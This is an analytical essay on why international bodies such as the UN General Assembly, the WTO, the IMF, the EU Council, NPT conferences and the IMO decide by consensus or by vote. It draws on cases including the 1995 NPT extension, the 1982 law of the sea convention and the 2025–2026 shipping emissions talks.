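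The pattern has continued in the session that began in September 2026. On 24 November the economic committee voted on nine of the 12 drafts it approved, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026).

### What did governments do when they lost consensus?

Many governments say they regret the votes. In December 2025 the European Union complained that members had called votes on almost all texts that used to pass by consensus, and that this undermined their collective efforts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. When the Assembly voted 144 to 10 in 2026 to reappoint the UN human rights chief, Ecuador, Iran and Paraguay said they regretted that delegations had not had enough time to reach consensus, according to the United Nations. None of the three had voted against the reappointment.

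Regret requires no concessions, however, and the majority has not been willing to make many to win back the last few objectors. In November 2026 the United States tried to weaken draft resolutions that mentioned the rights of women and girls, sexual orientation, gender identity and the International Criminal Court, but failed, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (2026). The sponsors preferred to keep their wording and accept a vote.

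Mexico drafts a resolution on drugs every two years, and the Assembly adopted the 2024 version without a vote. In *The 2026 drugs 'omnibus' resolution*, Phillips (2026) describes several compromises that the more progressive supporters of the next version made, including on harm reduction, the policy of making drug use less dangerous. The United States stayed out of months of negotiations and then forced a vote on 19 November, objecting to previously agreed language on gender and the UN's development goals. Phillips concludes that governments still value consensus but have given up on unanimity.

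Governments had planned to adopt a declaration on pandemics by consensus at a high-level meeting on 25 September 2026. The United States and a few others objected. The Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with two abstentions, according to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026).

So most governments seem to value consensus somewhat, but less than the content of these texts. They may also think that a vote of 181 to 1 carries nearly as much authority as adoption without a vote. The change is too recent to show whether the texts have lost influence.

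The budget is different because the UN Charter requires members to pay the shares the Assembly sets, and the UN would be in trouble if a large contributor refused. Nearly all budget resolutions still pass without a vote, which fits a fear of such a refusal better than a general wish for legitimacy. But all the legal committee's resolutions also pass without a vote, and they seldom require anyone to pay, though they may just be less controversial.

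### How market size influenced trade talks

The best-known argument that consensus hides power comes from Richard Steinberg, an American law professor who studied the GATT and the WTO. His paper *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) distinguishes two kinds of bargaining. In law-based bargaining, governments use only the rights that the rules give them, including the right to object. Each can refuse a deal that would harm it, so no member ends up worse off and all benefit roughly equally. In power-based bargaining, governments also use threats and rewards from outside the rules. The results can be very unequal and may leave some members worse off, even though nobody objects.

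In trade, much of this power comes from the size of a country's market. A small exporting country that cannot sell to the United States is in serious trouble, while the United States would lose little if it could not sell to that country. In the GATT's early years, the United States accounted for about 65 percent of the members' combined economic output and Britain for another 10 percent, according to *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg 2009). By 1973 the American share was below 40 percent and the European Community's was above 20 percent. The two began to coordinate, often bringing in Canada and Japan, and then presented the other members with finished decisions.

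Steinberg finds that members usually opened rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. His main example is the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO. Before it began, a group of developing countries and middle powers blocked consensus on its agenda. The United States, the European Community and Japan agreed to add subjects that the group wanted. As Lockwood Payton points out, they had good reason not to call a vote, which they would probably have lost.

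The round ended very differently. GATT's most-favoured-nation rule required each member to give every other member its lowest tariffs. A developing country could therefore refuse to sign a new agreement and still benefit when the large economies cut their tariffs. Most developing countries had refused several of the agreements that the United States and the European Community now wanted everyone to accept.

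In 1991 American and European negotiators agreed on a way around this, which they privately called "the power play". They would withdraw from the original 1947 GATT and sign a new treaty, the GATT 1994, with essentially the same content. Leaving the old treaty would end their duty to give its members their lowest tariffs. They would offer the same treatment under the new treaty, but only to countries that accepted all of the WTO's multilateral agreements. Diplomats called this condition the "single undertaking".

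Suppose a small country gains 10 from access to the two large markets and would lose 3 by accepting new agreements it dislikes. Under the old treaty, it could refuse the agreements and keep the 10. After the withdrawal, it would get 7 if it accepted and nothing if it refused. A sensible government would accept without objecting, even though it would end up with 3 less than before. It would still have the right to object, but objecting would no longer protect its market access.

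This case shows that a lack of objections does not always mean everyone is satisfied. It is weaker evidence about why powerful states would choose consensus, because the United States and the European Community could have made the same threat under majority rule. The other members might have voted against the new treaty, but they could not have forced the two largest economies to stay in the old one.

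Steinberg also argues that powerful states kept the rule because it helps them draft the final text. In long negotiations where anyone can object, they learn what other governments want and will tolerate. Consensus also lets everyone keep to the principle that states are equal while unequal power decides the result, which Steinberg calls "organized hypocrisy".

By 2009, Steinberg thought that the power play could not happen again. The European Community had trade agreements with about 40 countries, and the United States with 15. These agreements contained their own promises of favourable treatment, so the partners would keep their market access even if the Community and the United States left the WTO's treaties. Developing countries had also learned to combine their demands, which made it harder to win over one of them with a concession on a single subject.

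The WTO has kept its consensus rule even though it has mostly stopped producing large agreements. If consensus only disguised the wishes of the strongest members, they should have replaced it once it stopped serving them. India's veto of the investment agreement in 2024 also shows that the right to object can have real force, though India, with its large economy, can probably withstand pressure more easily than a small country could.

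### Does the IMF's consensus hide its weighted vote?

At the IMF, unlike in the GATT, powerful countries already have most of the votes. According to Lockwood Payton, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, made up about 15 percent of the Fund's membership in 2010 but had 64 percent of the votes. Even so, the Fund adopted its consensus procedure partly to give weaker members a sense of inclusion.

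Ngaire Woods, a political scientist at Oxford, doubts that they gained much. In a 2000 article that Lockwood Payton discusses, Woods argues that directors know how many votes each has and negotiate accordingly, so decisions come out much as they would in a weighted vote. But because the discussion is closed and leaves no public record of votes, outsiders cannot easily tell which governments got their way.

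The Fund's "sense of the meeting" rule supports much of this. Woods's comparison of actual decisions with hypothetical votes is harder to check, because it requires knowing how directors would have voted. The large shareholders may also make small concessions that no tally would reveal. If the Executive Board softened a loan condition to satisfy a few African directors, it would still look from outside as if the Board had done what its largest members wanted.

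Woods's complaint about secrecy applies whether or not small members receive such concessions, because citizens cannot hold their government responsible if they cannot find out what it supported. Consensus may therefore make the Fund less accountable to the public, even if it makes the Fund look more legitimate to governments.

### Do expected losers want consensus?

Lockwood Payton accepts that consensus can serve the powerful, but argues that weak states also want it when they expect to be outvoted. The theory starts from how two groups of countries would rank four possible rules, with 1 as the most preferred.

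| Rule | Developing countries | Industrialised powers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes weighted towards developing countries | 1 | 4 |
| One vote per state, simple majority | 2 | 3 |
| Consensus | 3 | 2 |
| Votes weighted towards industrialised countries | 4 | 1 |

Industrialised and developing countries rank the decision rules in exactly opposite orders. Industrialised countries would hardly ever join a body that gave developing countries most of the votes, so that option is effectively ruled out. Consensus is then a possible compromise because it is the second choice of both groups, and each prefers it to the rule under which the other would win.

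This would explain why powerful countries sought consensus in the General Assembly and the GATT after decolonisation, when new members could outvote them, and why they refused to negotiate under majority rule at the law of the sea conference. At the IMF, where countries that contribute more money have more votes, developing countries have the stronger reason to want consensus.

Lockwood Payton thinks consensus also helps rich countries persuade poor ones to drop their objections in exchange for aid, loans or support on another subject. A poor country may find such an offer easier to accept if it only has to keep quiet than if it has to vote publicly for something it opposed.

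To test the theory, Lockwood Payton compared the 18 organisations in her data that have both a written consensus procedure and a formal vote with 84 that have only a formal vote. At least one major power helped found 78 percent of the first group and 59 percent of the second. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant. If major powers made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 12 percent of the time, and researchers usually require 5 percent or less.

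Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because a major power's presence at the founding does not show who asked for consensus or who expected to be outvoted. Among the consensus organisations that major powers helped to found, 64 percent use weighted voting. Major powers have less to fear from a weighted vote, so consensus in these bodies looks more like a concession to weaker members. That fits the theory's general claim about expected losers, but not the idea that consensus mainly protects the strong. The data also leave out the General Assembly and the GATT, where the theory seems to work best.

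Since 2025 the United States has been forcing votes in the General Assembly even though it almost always expects to lose them, which is a problem for the theory. A government that expects to lose can gain from consensus only if the majority will make concessions to get it. If the majority refuses to change the text, or offers less than the objector wants, the objector may prefer to put its opposition on record by forcing a vote.

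The African, Caribbean and Pacific countries at the WTO do not fit the simplest version of the theory either. They strongly defend consensus, even though developing countries could win many votes there. They may expect other developing countries to vote against them. Many developing countries supported the investment agreement that India blocked, so a vote on it would not simply have set poor countries against rich ones.

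### Why would a minister hide a defeat?

National ministers adopt most EU laws in the Council of the European Union. They can pass many of these laws by qualified majority, but *Coalition Building and Consensus in the Council of the European Union* (Haege 2012) notes that they adopt most policies by consensus. Consensus here means that no government votes no or abstains, since an abstention has the same effect as a no vote under qualified majority.

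One explanation is that ministers want to avoid blame. A minister who dislikes a law that already has enough support to pass cannot stop it by voting no, and a no vote would let the opposition at home say the minister had failed in Brussels. If the minister votes yes, perhaps after getting a small change, the government can present the law as a success. Stephanie Novak and other researchers have argued that ministers often keep their disagreement to themselves for reasons like these.

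Governments that vote yes sometimes attach formal statements criticising parts of the law, so the voting record overstates how much they agree. This resembles Gould's argument that politicians value secrecy, but the meeting does not have to be secret, because ministers only need to avoid a public defeat.

A government can also vote no to avoid blame. If its voters dislike the decision more than they dislike losing, open opposition is safer. This may help explain why the Trump administration forces votes at the UN in New York that it is certain to lose. Its supporters are unlikely to see a vote of 181 to 1 against the United States as a failure of American diplomacy.

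Haege proposes a different explanation, which doesn't require ministers to want consensus or fear blame. A government that dislikes a proposal looks for others with similar views until together they have enough votes to block it. Other governments do the same, and the groups then have to compromise.

Suppose 15 governments have one vote each, and a law needs 11 votes. Any five can block it. If they form three groups of five, the text has to satisfy all three, so everyone votes yes. If the law needed only eight votes, blocking it would take eight governments. Two separate groups could not both be that large, so the majority could ignore more of its opponents.

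Haege's computer simulation of this process produced rates of consensus close to the actual rates in the Council from 1994, when voting records begin, to 2006. A case study of an EU law on batteries also suggested that the simulation's assumptions were realistic. In the simulation, a higher voting threshold leads to larger winning coalitions, but adding more members does not.

If Haege is right, consensus in the Council depends on the possibility of a vote. Governments join blocking groups because the others could otherwise outvote them, and those that cannot find enough partners have little influence. A close match between Haege's explanation and the overall rate of consensus does not prove the explanation, because ministers who hid their defeats would produce a similar record.

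### How could researchers tell these explanations apart?

Researchers could compare what ministers wanted at the start of a negotiation with what they got. If Haege is right, governments that vote yes should usually have won concessions as part of a blocking group. If ministers are mainly avoiding blame, many should vote for laws that left out what they had asked for. They should also oppose laws more freely when nobody outside the room can learn how they voted.

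The same kind of comparison could test Steinberg's and Woods's arguments. If consensus protects members equally, an objection from Fiji should change a draft about as often as one from the United States. If it favors powerful members, those with larger markets should win more concessions at the WTO, and those with more votes should win more at the IMF. Researchers would need early drafts and records of who objected to them, which governments often keep private.

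If Lockwood Payton's theory is right, the same government will defend consensus where it expects to lose a vote, call for votes where it expects to win, and change its position when the majority changes. To test this, researchers would have to work out the likely majority on each subject, because countries grouped under broad labels such as "developing countries" disagree too often to be treated as a bloc.

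The sudden increase in General Assembly votes gives researchers an unusual chance to test whether consensus makes decisions more legitimate. Many resolutions return every year or two, so researchers could find those whose wording barely changed when the Assembly began to vote on them. They could then check whether governments that still support a text cite it less often or do less to carry it out than before. They would have to exclude the United States, whose own policies changed at the same time.

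Survey experiments could test the effect on the public. Researchers could describe the same decision to everyone but tell some people that no country objected, some that it passed by 181 votes to 1, and some that it passed by 120 to 60. They could also tell some of the first group that two large economies had threatened to close their markets to any country that refused. If those people found the decision much less legitimate than the rest of their group did, its apparent legitimacy depended on people not knowing about the threat.

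## How do package deals make a vote unnecessary?

Negotiators can also avoid a vote with a package deal, in which governments that lose on one subject gain on another. Political scientists call this issue linkage.

### Why one vote can undo a package

Suppose 100 states are writing rules for the sea. Sixty have long coasts and want exclusive rights to fish and oil in a wide offshore zone. The other 40 have large fleets and want guaranteed passage through narrow straits.

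| | Each coastal state | Each fleet state |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore zones | +4 | −2 |
| Passage through straits | −1 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

If the states vote on each subject by simple majority, the coastal states win the zones by 60 votes to 40 and defeat passage by the same margin. Each coastal state gains 4, more than the 3 it would get from the package. So linking the subjects does not by itself give a majority a reason to seek consensus.

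The calculation changes if the fleet states can ignore the result and keep fishing in the zones. The zones might then be worth only 1 to each coastal state, and the coastal states would do better with the package. If the coastal states agreed to both parts and then voted down the passage rules, the fleet states would no longer have a reason to respect the zones. Each side therefore has to protect the part of the deal it dislikes, or the negotiators would have to start again.

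A vote on the whole package is less dangerous, but it makes every government declare itself for or against everything in the package, including the parts that government dislikes.

### Extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a bargain. Most of its members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five members the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate on disarmament.

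Italy, Germany and Sweden were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever, according to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995). The drafters therefore gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, starting in 1970. Under Article X(2), a majority of the parties would then decide whether to continue it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision would bind the parties that disagreed, although any party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

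The treaty had 178 parties when they met in New York on 17 April 1995, so 90 votes could make it permanent. All the nuclear powers except China had campaigned hard for this, sending envoys around the world. Some governments with no nuclear industry promised their support in return for aid or trade favours. Many developing countries preferred a series of 25-year extensions because they feared that the nuclear powers would lose interest in disarmament once the treaty was permanent.

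Canada collected signatures for a one-line proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely. The proposal had at least 90 signatures by the third week of the conference and more than 110 by the day of the decision.

The majority was a little less secure than it looks from these numbers, because delegates had not agreed on how to vote. Western and Eastern European countries wanted an open roll call. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, wanted a secret ballot to protect governments from pressure. Al Gore, the American vice president, told the conference that a secret ballot would undermine the democratic spirit of the decision.

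Mexico had also proposed an indefinite extension, but with disarmament measures attached, and many sponsors of Canada's proposal liked the idea. Delegates would have voted on all the proposals at once. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, later thought that Canada's version might not have won. His memoir, *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell 2005), is the fullest account of how he avoided the vote.

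### What did the majority pay for agreement?

Dhanapala spoke to every delegation that had not declared its position. He found that most parties favoured a permanent treaty but that many also wanted more progress on disarmament. He brought 25 countries together for private talks, and by the end of the second week they were working mainly on what should accompany the extension.

South Africa, which had dismantled its own nuclear weapons, suggested a stronger process for reviewing the treaty and principles for judging whether governments kept their promises. Dhanapala turned these ideas into two decisions and added a third on the extension. Indonesia, which led the supporters of 25-year periods, persuaded him to link the decisions more explicitly.

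On 8 May Dhanapala obtained a 48-hour delay so that delegates could keep negotiating instead of voting. The next day, 14 Arab states introduced a resolution criticising Israel, which had nuclear facilities outside international inspection and had not joined the treaty. The United States refused to let the conference single out Israel. After another day's delay, the Arab states accepted a milder text that called on all countries in the region to join the treaty and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In exchange, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored it. Dhanapala believed that the parties would not have extended the treaty without a vote if they had not settled this dispute.

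Canada's signatures left the opponents little chance of limiting the extension, so they concentrated on the accompanying conditions, where they still got less than they wanted. Only the extension was legally binding. Dhanapala called the other two decisions "politically binding", and they contained no date for eliminating nuclear weapons. Malaysia complained afterwards that the nuclear powers had rejected firm deadlines because they were confident they had the votes.

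The nuclear powers still had good reasons to make concessions. Dhanapala feared that a divided vote would suggest the parties had little confidence in the treaty, and even the governments that thought a bare majority was legally sufficient wanted a much larger one. Inspectors can check only some of what the treaty requires, so it depends heavily on its members' willingness to obey it. Some supporters of permanence wanted the disarmament promises for their own sake, and might have switched to Mexico's proposal if they had gotten nothing. The promises also committed the nuclear powers to fairly little, since they set few deadlines and no penalties.

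### Did the parties decide by consensus?

Dhanapala's draft of 7 May said that the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension. Some governments were willing to acknowledge the majority but did not want to appear to have joined it, so he removed those two words. The final text, the United Nations' *Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), says that "as a majority exists among States party to the Treaty", the treaty shall continue in force indefinitely.

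On 11 May Dhanapala asked whether anyone objected to adopting the three decisions without a vote, and nobody did. The conference then adopted the Middle East resolution the same way, after a last-minute change to satisfy Iran. Of the 175 parties attending, only North Korea took no part.

The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) contains many of the objections that immediately followed. Malaysia stated "categorically" that the extension lacked the conference's consensus, and said that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. Nigeria could not support the extension but would not block the majority. Syria and Egypt refused to endorse a permanent treaty while Israel remained outside it. China, however, called the decision unanimous.

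That afternoon, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995), Iraq's delegate called the result "the tyranny of the majority par excellence" and said that Iraq would have voted no. He also argued that the procedure violated Article X(2). That argument is weak, because the article requires a majority but does not specify a ballot, and more than half of the parties had put their names to Canada's proposal.

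No delegation present had formally objected, so this was consensus in the usual diplomatic sense. But the parties agreed only that a majority existed, which anyone could confirm by counting the signatures, not that the majority was right. The wording let opponents give way without changing their position, and it gave supporters a legal basis that did not depend on whether the decision counted as consensus.

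The parties also disagreed about whether the extension depended on the other two decisions in the package. Iran said it did. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), the nuclear powers and their allies regarded each decision as independent. The extension's preamble emphasises the other two decisions, but its operative sentence contains no condition, so a party that felt cheated could complain or withdraw but could not claim that the treaty had expired.

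### How did the promises fare?

| What the parties agreed to pursue in 1995 | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 | Governments completed it on time, but too few of the required states have ratified it for it to enter into force |
| A treaty to stop producing nuclear material for weapons | They have not concluded one |
| Steady cuts in nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia have far fewer than in 1995, but New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, has expired |
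| A stronger review process | The parties meet more often between review conferences, but the last three conferences failed to agree on an outcome |
| A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The zone does not exist |

In the Acronym Institute's view, the nuclear powers soon seemed to regret how much they had agreed to. A preparatory meeting in 1998 collapsed partly because the United States and Egypt disagreed about the status of the Middle East resolution. The parties agreed on new disarmament plans in 2000 and 2010, but a policy brief from CIRGOM, at Laval University in Quebec, describes those plans as largely unimplemented.

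Issues left unresolved in 1995 helped cause a failure in 2015, when the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the terms for a conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its forces occupied. At the next review conference, in April and May 2026, the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

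The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had tried to get agreement by removing disputed subjects. He cut the draft from 13 pages to eight, dropping paragraphs on North Korea and on the storage of one country's nuclear weapons in another. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes that delegates also lost the principle that a permanent treaty does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons permanently. That assurance had helped sceptics accept the treaty's permanent extension in 1995.

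Dhanapala had built agreement by adding things that reluctant governments wanted. Viet instead removed things that somebody disliked, so fewer governments had a reason to defend the text. By the last day, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the conference adopted the text. Viet never asked the delegates to adopt it, so no government had to block it openly.

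The United States then proposed to save the section on the review process by adopting it separately. Japan agreed, but Russia and China refused, and China's delegate objected to picking out one part of the package. Linking the subjects had helped the parties agree in 1995, but in 2026 it meant that a dispute about Iran blocked a section that had little to do with Iran.

The failures in 2022 and 2026 came mainly from immediate disputes arising from wars, but broken promises also made a new bargain harder. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate, though the original deal depended on connecting them.

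### The law of the sea

Governments negotiated a much larger package at the law of the sea conference of 1973 to 1982. Coastal states wanted control of resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Naval powers wanted the right to send their ships through straits and their aircraft over them. Developing countries wanted an international authority to control mining on the deep seabed and share the proceeds.

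The General Assembly approved the gentleman's agreement against early voting in November 1973, and the conference attached it to its rules the following year. The Assembly reasoned, in the text recorded by the United Nations, that ocean problems "are closely interrelated and need to be considered as a whole". According to the United Nations (2014), delegates recognised that simply voting through the majority's view would not produce a lasting legal order.

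The rules made voting slow as well as difficult. When a matter of substance first came up for a vote, the president could postpone the vote for up to ten days, and had to do so if 15 delegations asked. The two-thirds majority needed to end the search for consensus also had to include more than half of the states taking part in the session. A group with just over a third of the votes could therefore keep everyone negotiating, but a smaller group could only delay the vote.

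By 1980 the delegates had settled most of the text. Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in January 1981, then reopened the seabed rules. It objected to limits on how much companies could mine, to a duty to share mining technology, and to a clause that let later amendments bind states that had not ratified them.

The sponsors of changes to these rules thought most of the problems could be solved. But disagreement over the mining limits sometimes made the other problems harder, according to a United Nations record from April 1982. One participant warned that month that amending one part of the package could have "drastic implications for the whole" (United Nations, 1982).

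Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's president, postponed the votes on amendments while he looked for a compromise. The United Nations' *174th Plenary meeting* (1982) records his report on these efforts on 23 April. The conference decided that it had exhausted the search for agreement. Sponsors withdrew most of the amendments, and the few that went to a vote failed. On 30 April the United States requested a vote on the whole convention, and the conference adopted it by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted no, for their own reasons. The abstainers included Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union.

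The convention won 97 percent of the votes cast for or against it, but it lacked the backing of the countries with most of the money and technology for seabed mining. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. Other industrial countries signed but delayed ratification. By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications, nearly all from developing countries, that it needed to enter into force a year later.

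The United States also chose which parts of the package to follow. In 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile zone and announced that the country would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, which he regarded as customary law. This let the United States keep much of what it had gained in the negotiations without accepting the seabed rules. When the WTO was founded, the United States and the European Community could prevent such selective acceptance by withholding market access. Supporters of the law of the sea convention had no comparable threat, since they could hardly close the world's straits to American ships.

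Governments reopened the seabed rules in informal talks that began in 1990. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The agreement removed the mining limits and the compulsory sharing of technology, and it overrides the 1982 rules where the two conflict. Under the agreement, the seabed authority normally decides by consensus. If its council does vote on a matter of substance, the decision usually needs a two-thirds majority, and certain groups of members, such as the largest investors in seabed mining, can block it. Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia then joined the convention, but the United States never has.

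The majority won the vote in 1982, but 12 years later it gave up much of what it had won. It did so partly because it had failed to persuade the industrial states, but also because seabed mining had come to look less profitable and support for state control of industry had weakened after the Cold War. These changes made the old rules less valuable to their defenders. Calling the vote was not necessarily a mistake, because without it the rest of the convention might have waited another decade for a compromise on mining that nobody yet wanted.

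### What does a package deal need?

Package deals explain consensus best when an agreement is large and offers something to everyone. They explain less well why WTO members avoid voting on a single waiver, unless governments expect others to return their concessions in a later decision.

Even when there is plenty to trade, negotiators need time to learn what each government wants. The 1995 NPT conference lasted only four weeks, but preparatory meetings had begun two years earlier. Delegates also had a deadline, because the treaty required a decision on its future. The law of the sea conference had no deadline like this and took nine years. By making the NPT permanent, the parties removed the pressure that had helped them agree in 1995, and the treaty remained in force when they failed to agree in 2026.

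The gains must also be divisible, so that negotiators can give each side part of what it wants. They can adjust the width of a zone or the date of a test ban. A middle position on whether to name Iran is harder to find, although negotiators could have offered Iran something on another subject. Such an offer works only if the objector cares enough about the other subject and believes the promise will be kept.

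Trust matters most when one side delivers first. A government asked to give up something worth 4 now, in return for a promise worth 10 if kept, should accept only if it thinks the others are more than 40 percent likely to keep it. The side payments in Maggi and Morelli's model carry the same risk. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund reduces the risk by paying for projects while developing countries phase out ozone-depleting chemicals.

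In 1995 the nuclear powers received a permanent treaty at once, while the other parties had to wait for disarmament. Indonesia's proposal to extend the treaty in 25-year periods would have given those parties another chance to judge the results in 2020. But they might not have dared to end the treaty then, since that would also have freed their neighbours to build nuclear weapons.

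## What happens when states do vote against strong opposition?

In 1982, the law of the sea conference put its convention to a vote, and the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling. Governments seldom outvote opponents who care strongly about the result. The most recent example is greenhouse gas emissions from ships, which governments voted on twice in 2025. In December 2026 they avoided a third vote.

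### A price on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has 176 member states. It usually decides by consensus, but any member may ask for a vote. In 2023 its members agreed that international shipping, which produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, should reach net zero by about 2050. The target was not binding, so they began negotiating rules to enforce it.

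More than 60 countries, including the Pacific islands, wanted a levy on every tonne of ships' emissions. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and others preferred a system of tradable credits, in which ships would pay only for emissions above a limit. According to an analysis quoted in *Q&A* (Gabbatiss, 2025), the levy's supporters probably had enough votes to win. They dropped it anyway because they wanted wider agreement and did not think the opponents would change their position.

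The compromise, called the Net-Zero Framework, sets two limits on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses. In 2028 the easier limit would be 4 percent below the level of ordinary ship fuel and the stricter one 17 percent below. By 2035 they would be 30 and 43 percent below. Ships would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the easier limit and $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits. A ship 10 percent below the ordinary level in 2028, for example, would pay the lower price on the remaining 7 points. Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the payments to bring in $11–12 billion a year at first, to fund cleaner fuels and help poorer countries.

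On 11 April 2025 the IMO's environment committee was about to approve the draft when Saudi Arabia, which opposed it, asked for a roll-call vote. The draft passed by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to the IMO's official report of the session; 40 votes were needed. Sixteen states, including Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, then reserved their position on the final adoption. Pacific island states abstained because they found the draft too weak. The levy's supporters had therefore made a large concession to reach consensus, but the decision still went to a vote.

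At that session the committee also set stricter efficiency targets for ships, without a roll call. Saudi Arabia, Iran and Venezuela reserved their position on those targets too, but did not force a vote.

### How a vote postponed the decision

The April vote only approved the draft for circulation. Adopting it required amending the air pollution annex of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, and only the annex's 108 parties could vote on that. According to the IMO's guide to the framework, an amendment needs a two-thirds majority of the parties voting yes or no, so abstentions do not count. It then takes effect by tacit acceptance unless a third of the parties object or the objectors have at least half of the world's shipping tonnage. An amendment that takes effect does not bind parties that formally objected.

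Governments planned to adopt the framework at a special session of the committee in October, which gave opponents six months to campaign against it. The United States had walked out of the April talks and warned of "reciprocal measures". In August, Rubio, Lutnick and two other members of President Trump's cabinet called the framework a global carbon tax on Americans in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. They told other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if it failed to stop the plan. Just before the session, the US government listed possible penalties for countries that sponsored the framework. These included sanctions, port fees and restrictions on visas and access to ports, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025).

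*US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) reports European officials' claims that American officials put personal pressure on negotiators, summoning them to the embassy in London and threatening their relatives' visas. The European officials spoke anonymously, and most were passing on what delegates had told them. But the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said on the record that he had never experienced such a meeting in 28 years at the organisation (interview in Perry, 2025, *UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize*).

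The session opened on 14 October and spent much of the week on procedure. The United States and Saudi Arabia wanted to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, which would require governments to approve the rules before they could take effect. On the last afternoon, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, to "take a pause and choose unity". The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* (2025). Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained instead of voting with most of the European Union.

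Saudi Arabia called for both votes in 2025, losing the first and winning the second. States can use majority voting to stop work as well as finish it, and in this case stopping was easier. The motion to adjourn needed only 54 of the 106 votes cast, whereas adoption needed a two-thirds majority. More states could also vote on adjournment. Of the 127 that voted or abstained, at least 19 were not parties to the annex, so they could not have voted on adopting the framework. The totals don't show whether these states decided the result, but the motion would have failed if four of its supporters had switched sides.

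The threats also show that voting has a disadvantage for weaker states. In Steinberg's account of trade talks, powerful governments used pressure from outside the rules to obtain consensus. The United States used similar pressure to influence a vote, and a roll call shows which governments to punish. When members adopt a text by consensus, a small country that supports it can go unnoticed.

### How governments avoided a third vote

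IMO (2025) announced that members would use the year to work towards consensus. When the committee met again in the spring of 2026, nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework. They agreed to let governments propose changes to the approved draft and provisionally set the special session for 4 December. In IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026), Dominguez said they were "back on track" but had to rebuild trust. The American State Department described the same outcome as a victory. In *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, its spokesman, Pigott (2026), said the United States and its partners had forced the organisation to negotiate on alternatives.

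When a working group met in the last week of November, most of the states that spoke still supported the framework's main features, according to UCL researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Japan and Singapore led informal talks and summarised them, but some governments objected even to formally recognising the summary.

The committee then opened its regular session on 30 November and extended it through 4 December, the day set aside for the special session. That ruled out a vote on adopting the framework, because governments had circulated it for adoption only at the special session (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026).

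Instead, the committee approved the outline of a new package, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes. The two limits would start as one and separate at an unspecified later date, and governments would have to renegotiate the targets. Shipping companies could also comply by investing in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the common fund. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries behind this idea. The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

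At a press conference, Dominguez explained the decision not to vote by saying that members wanted a compromise that could bring countries together (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, Xinhua). He said that if they forced a decision at the expense of unity, they might find it harder to write the guidelines and set up the system for certifying fuels afterwards.

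This is a milder form of the fear that outvoted states will not comply. It is partly justified, because the rules depend on governments agreeing on how to measure the emissions of dozens of fuels. But outvoted states could not have escaped the framework entirely. Governments may inspect foreign ships in their ports, and MARPOL bars its parties from treating the ships of non-parties more favourably. A tanker registered in an objecting country would still have faced inspectors in Rotterdam or Shanghai, as long as the EU and China applied the rules.

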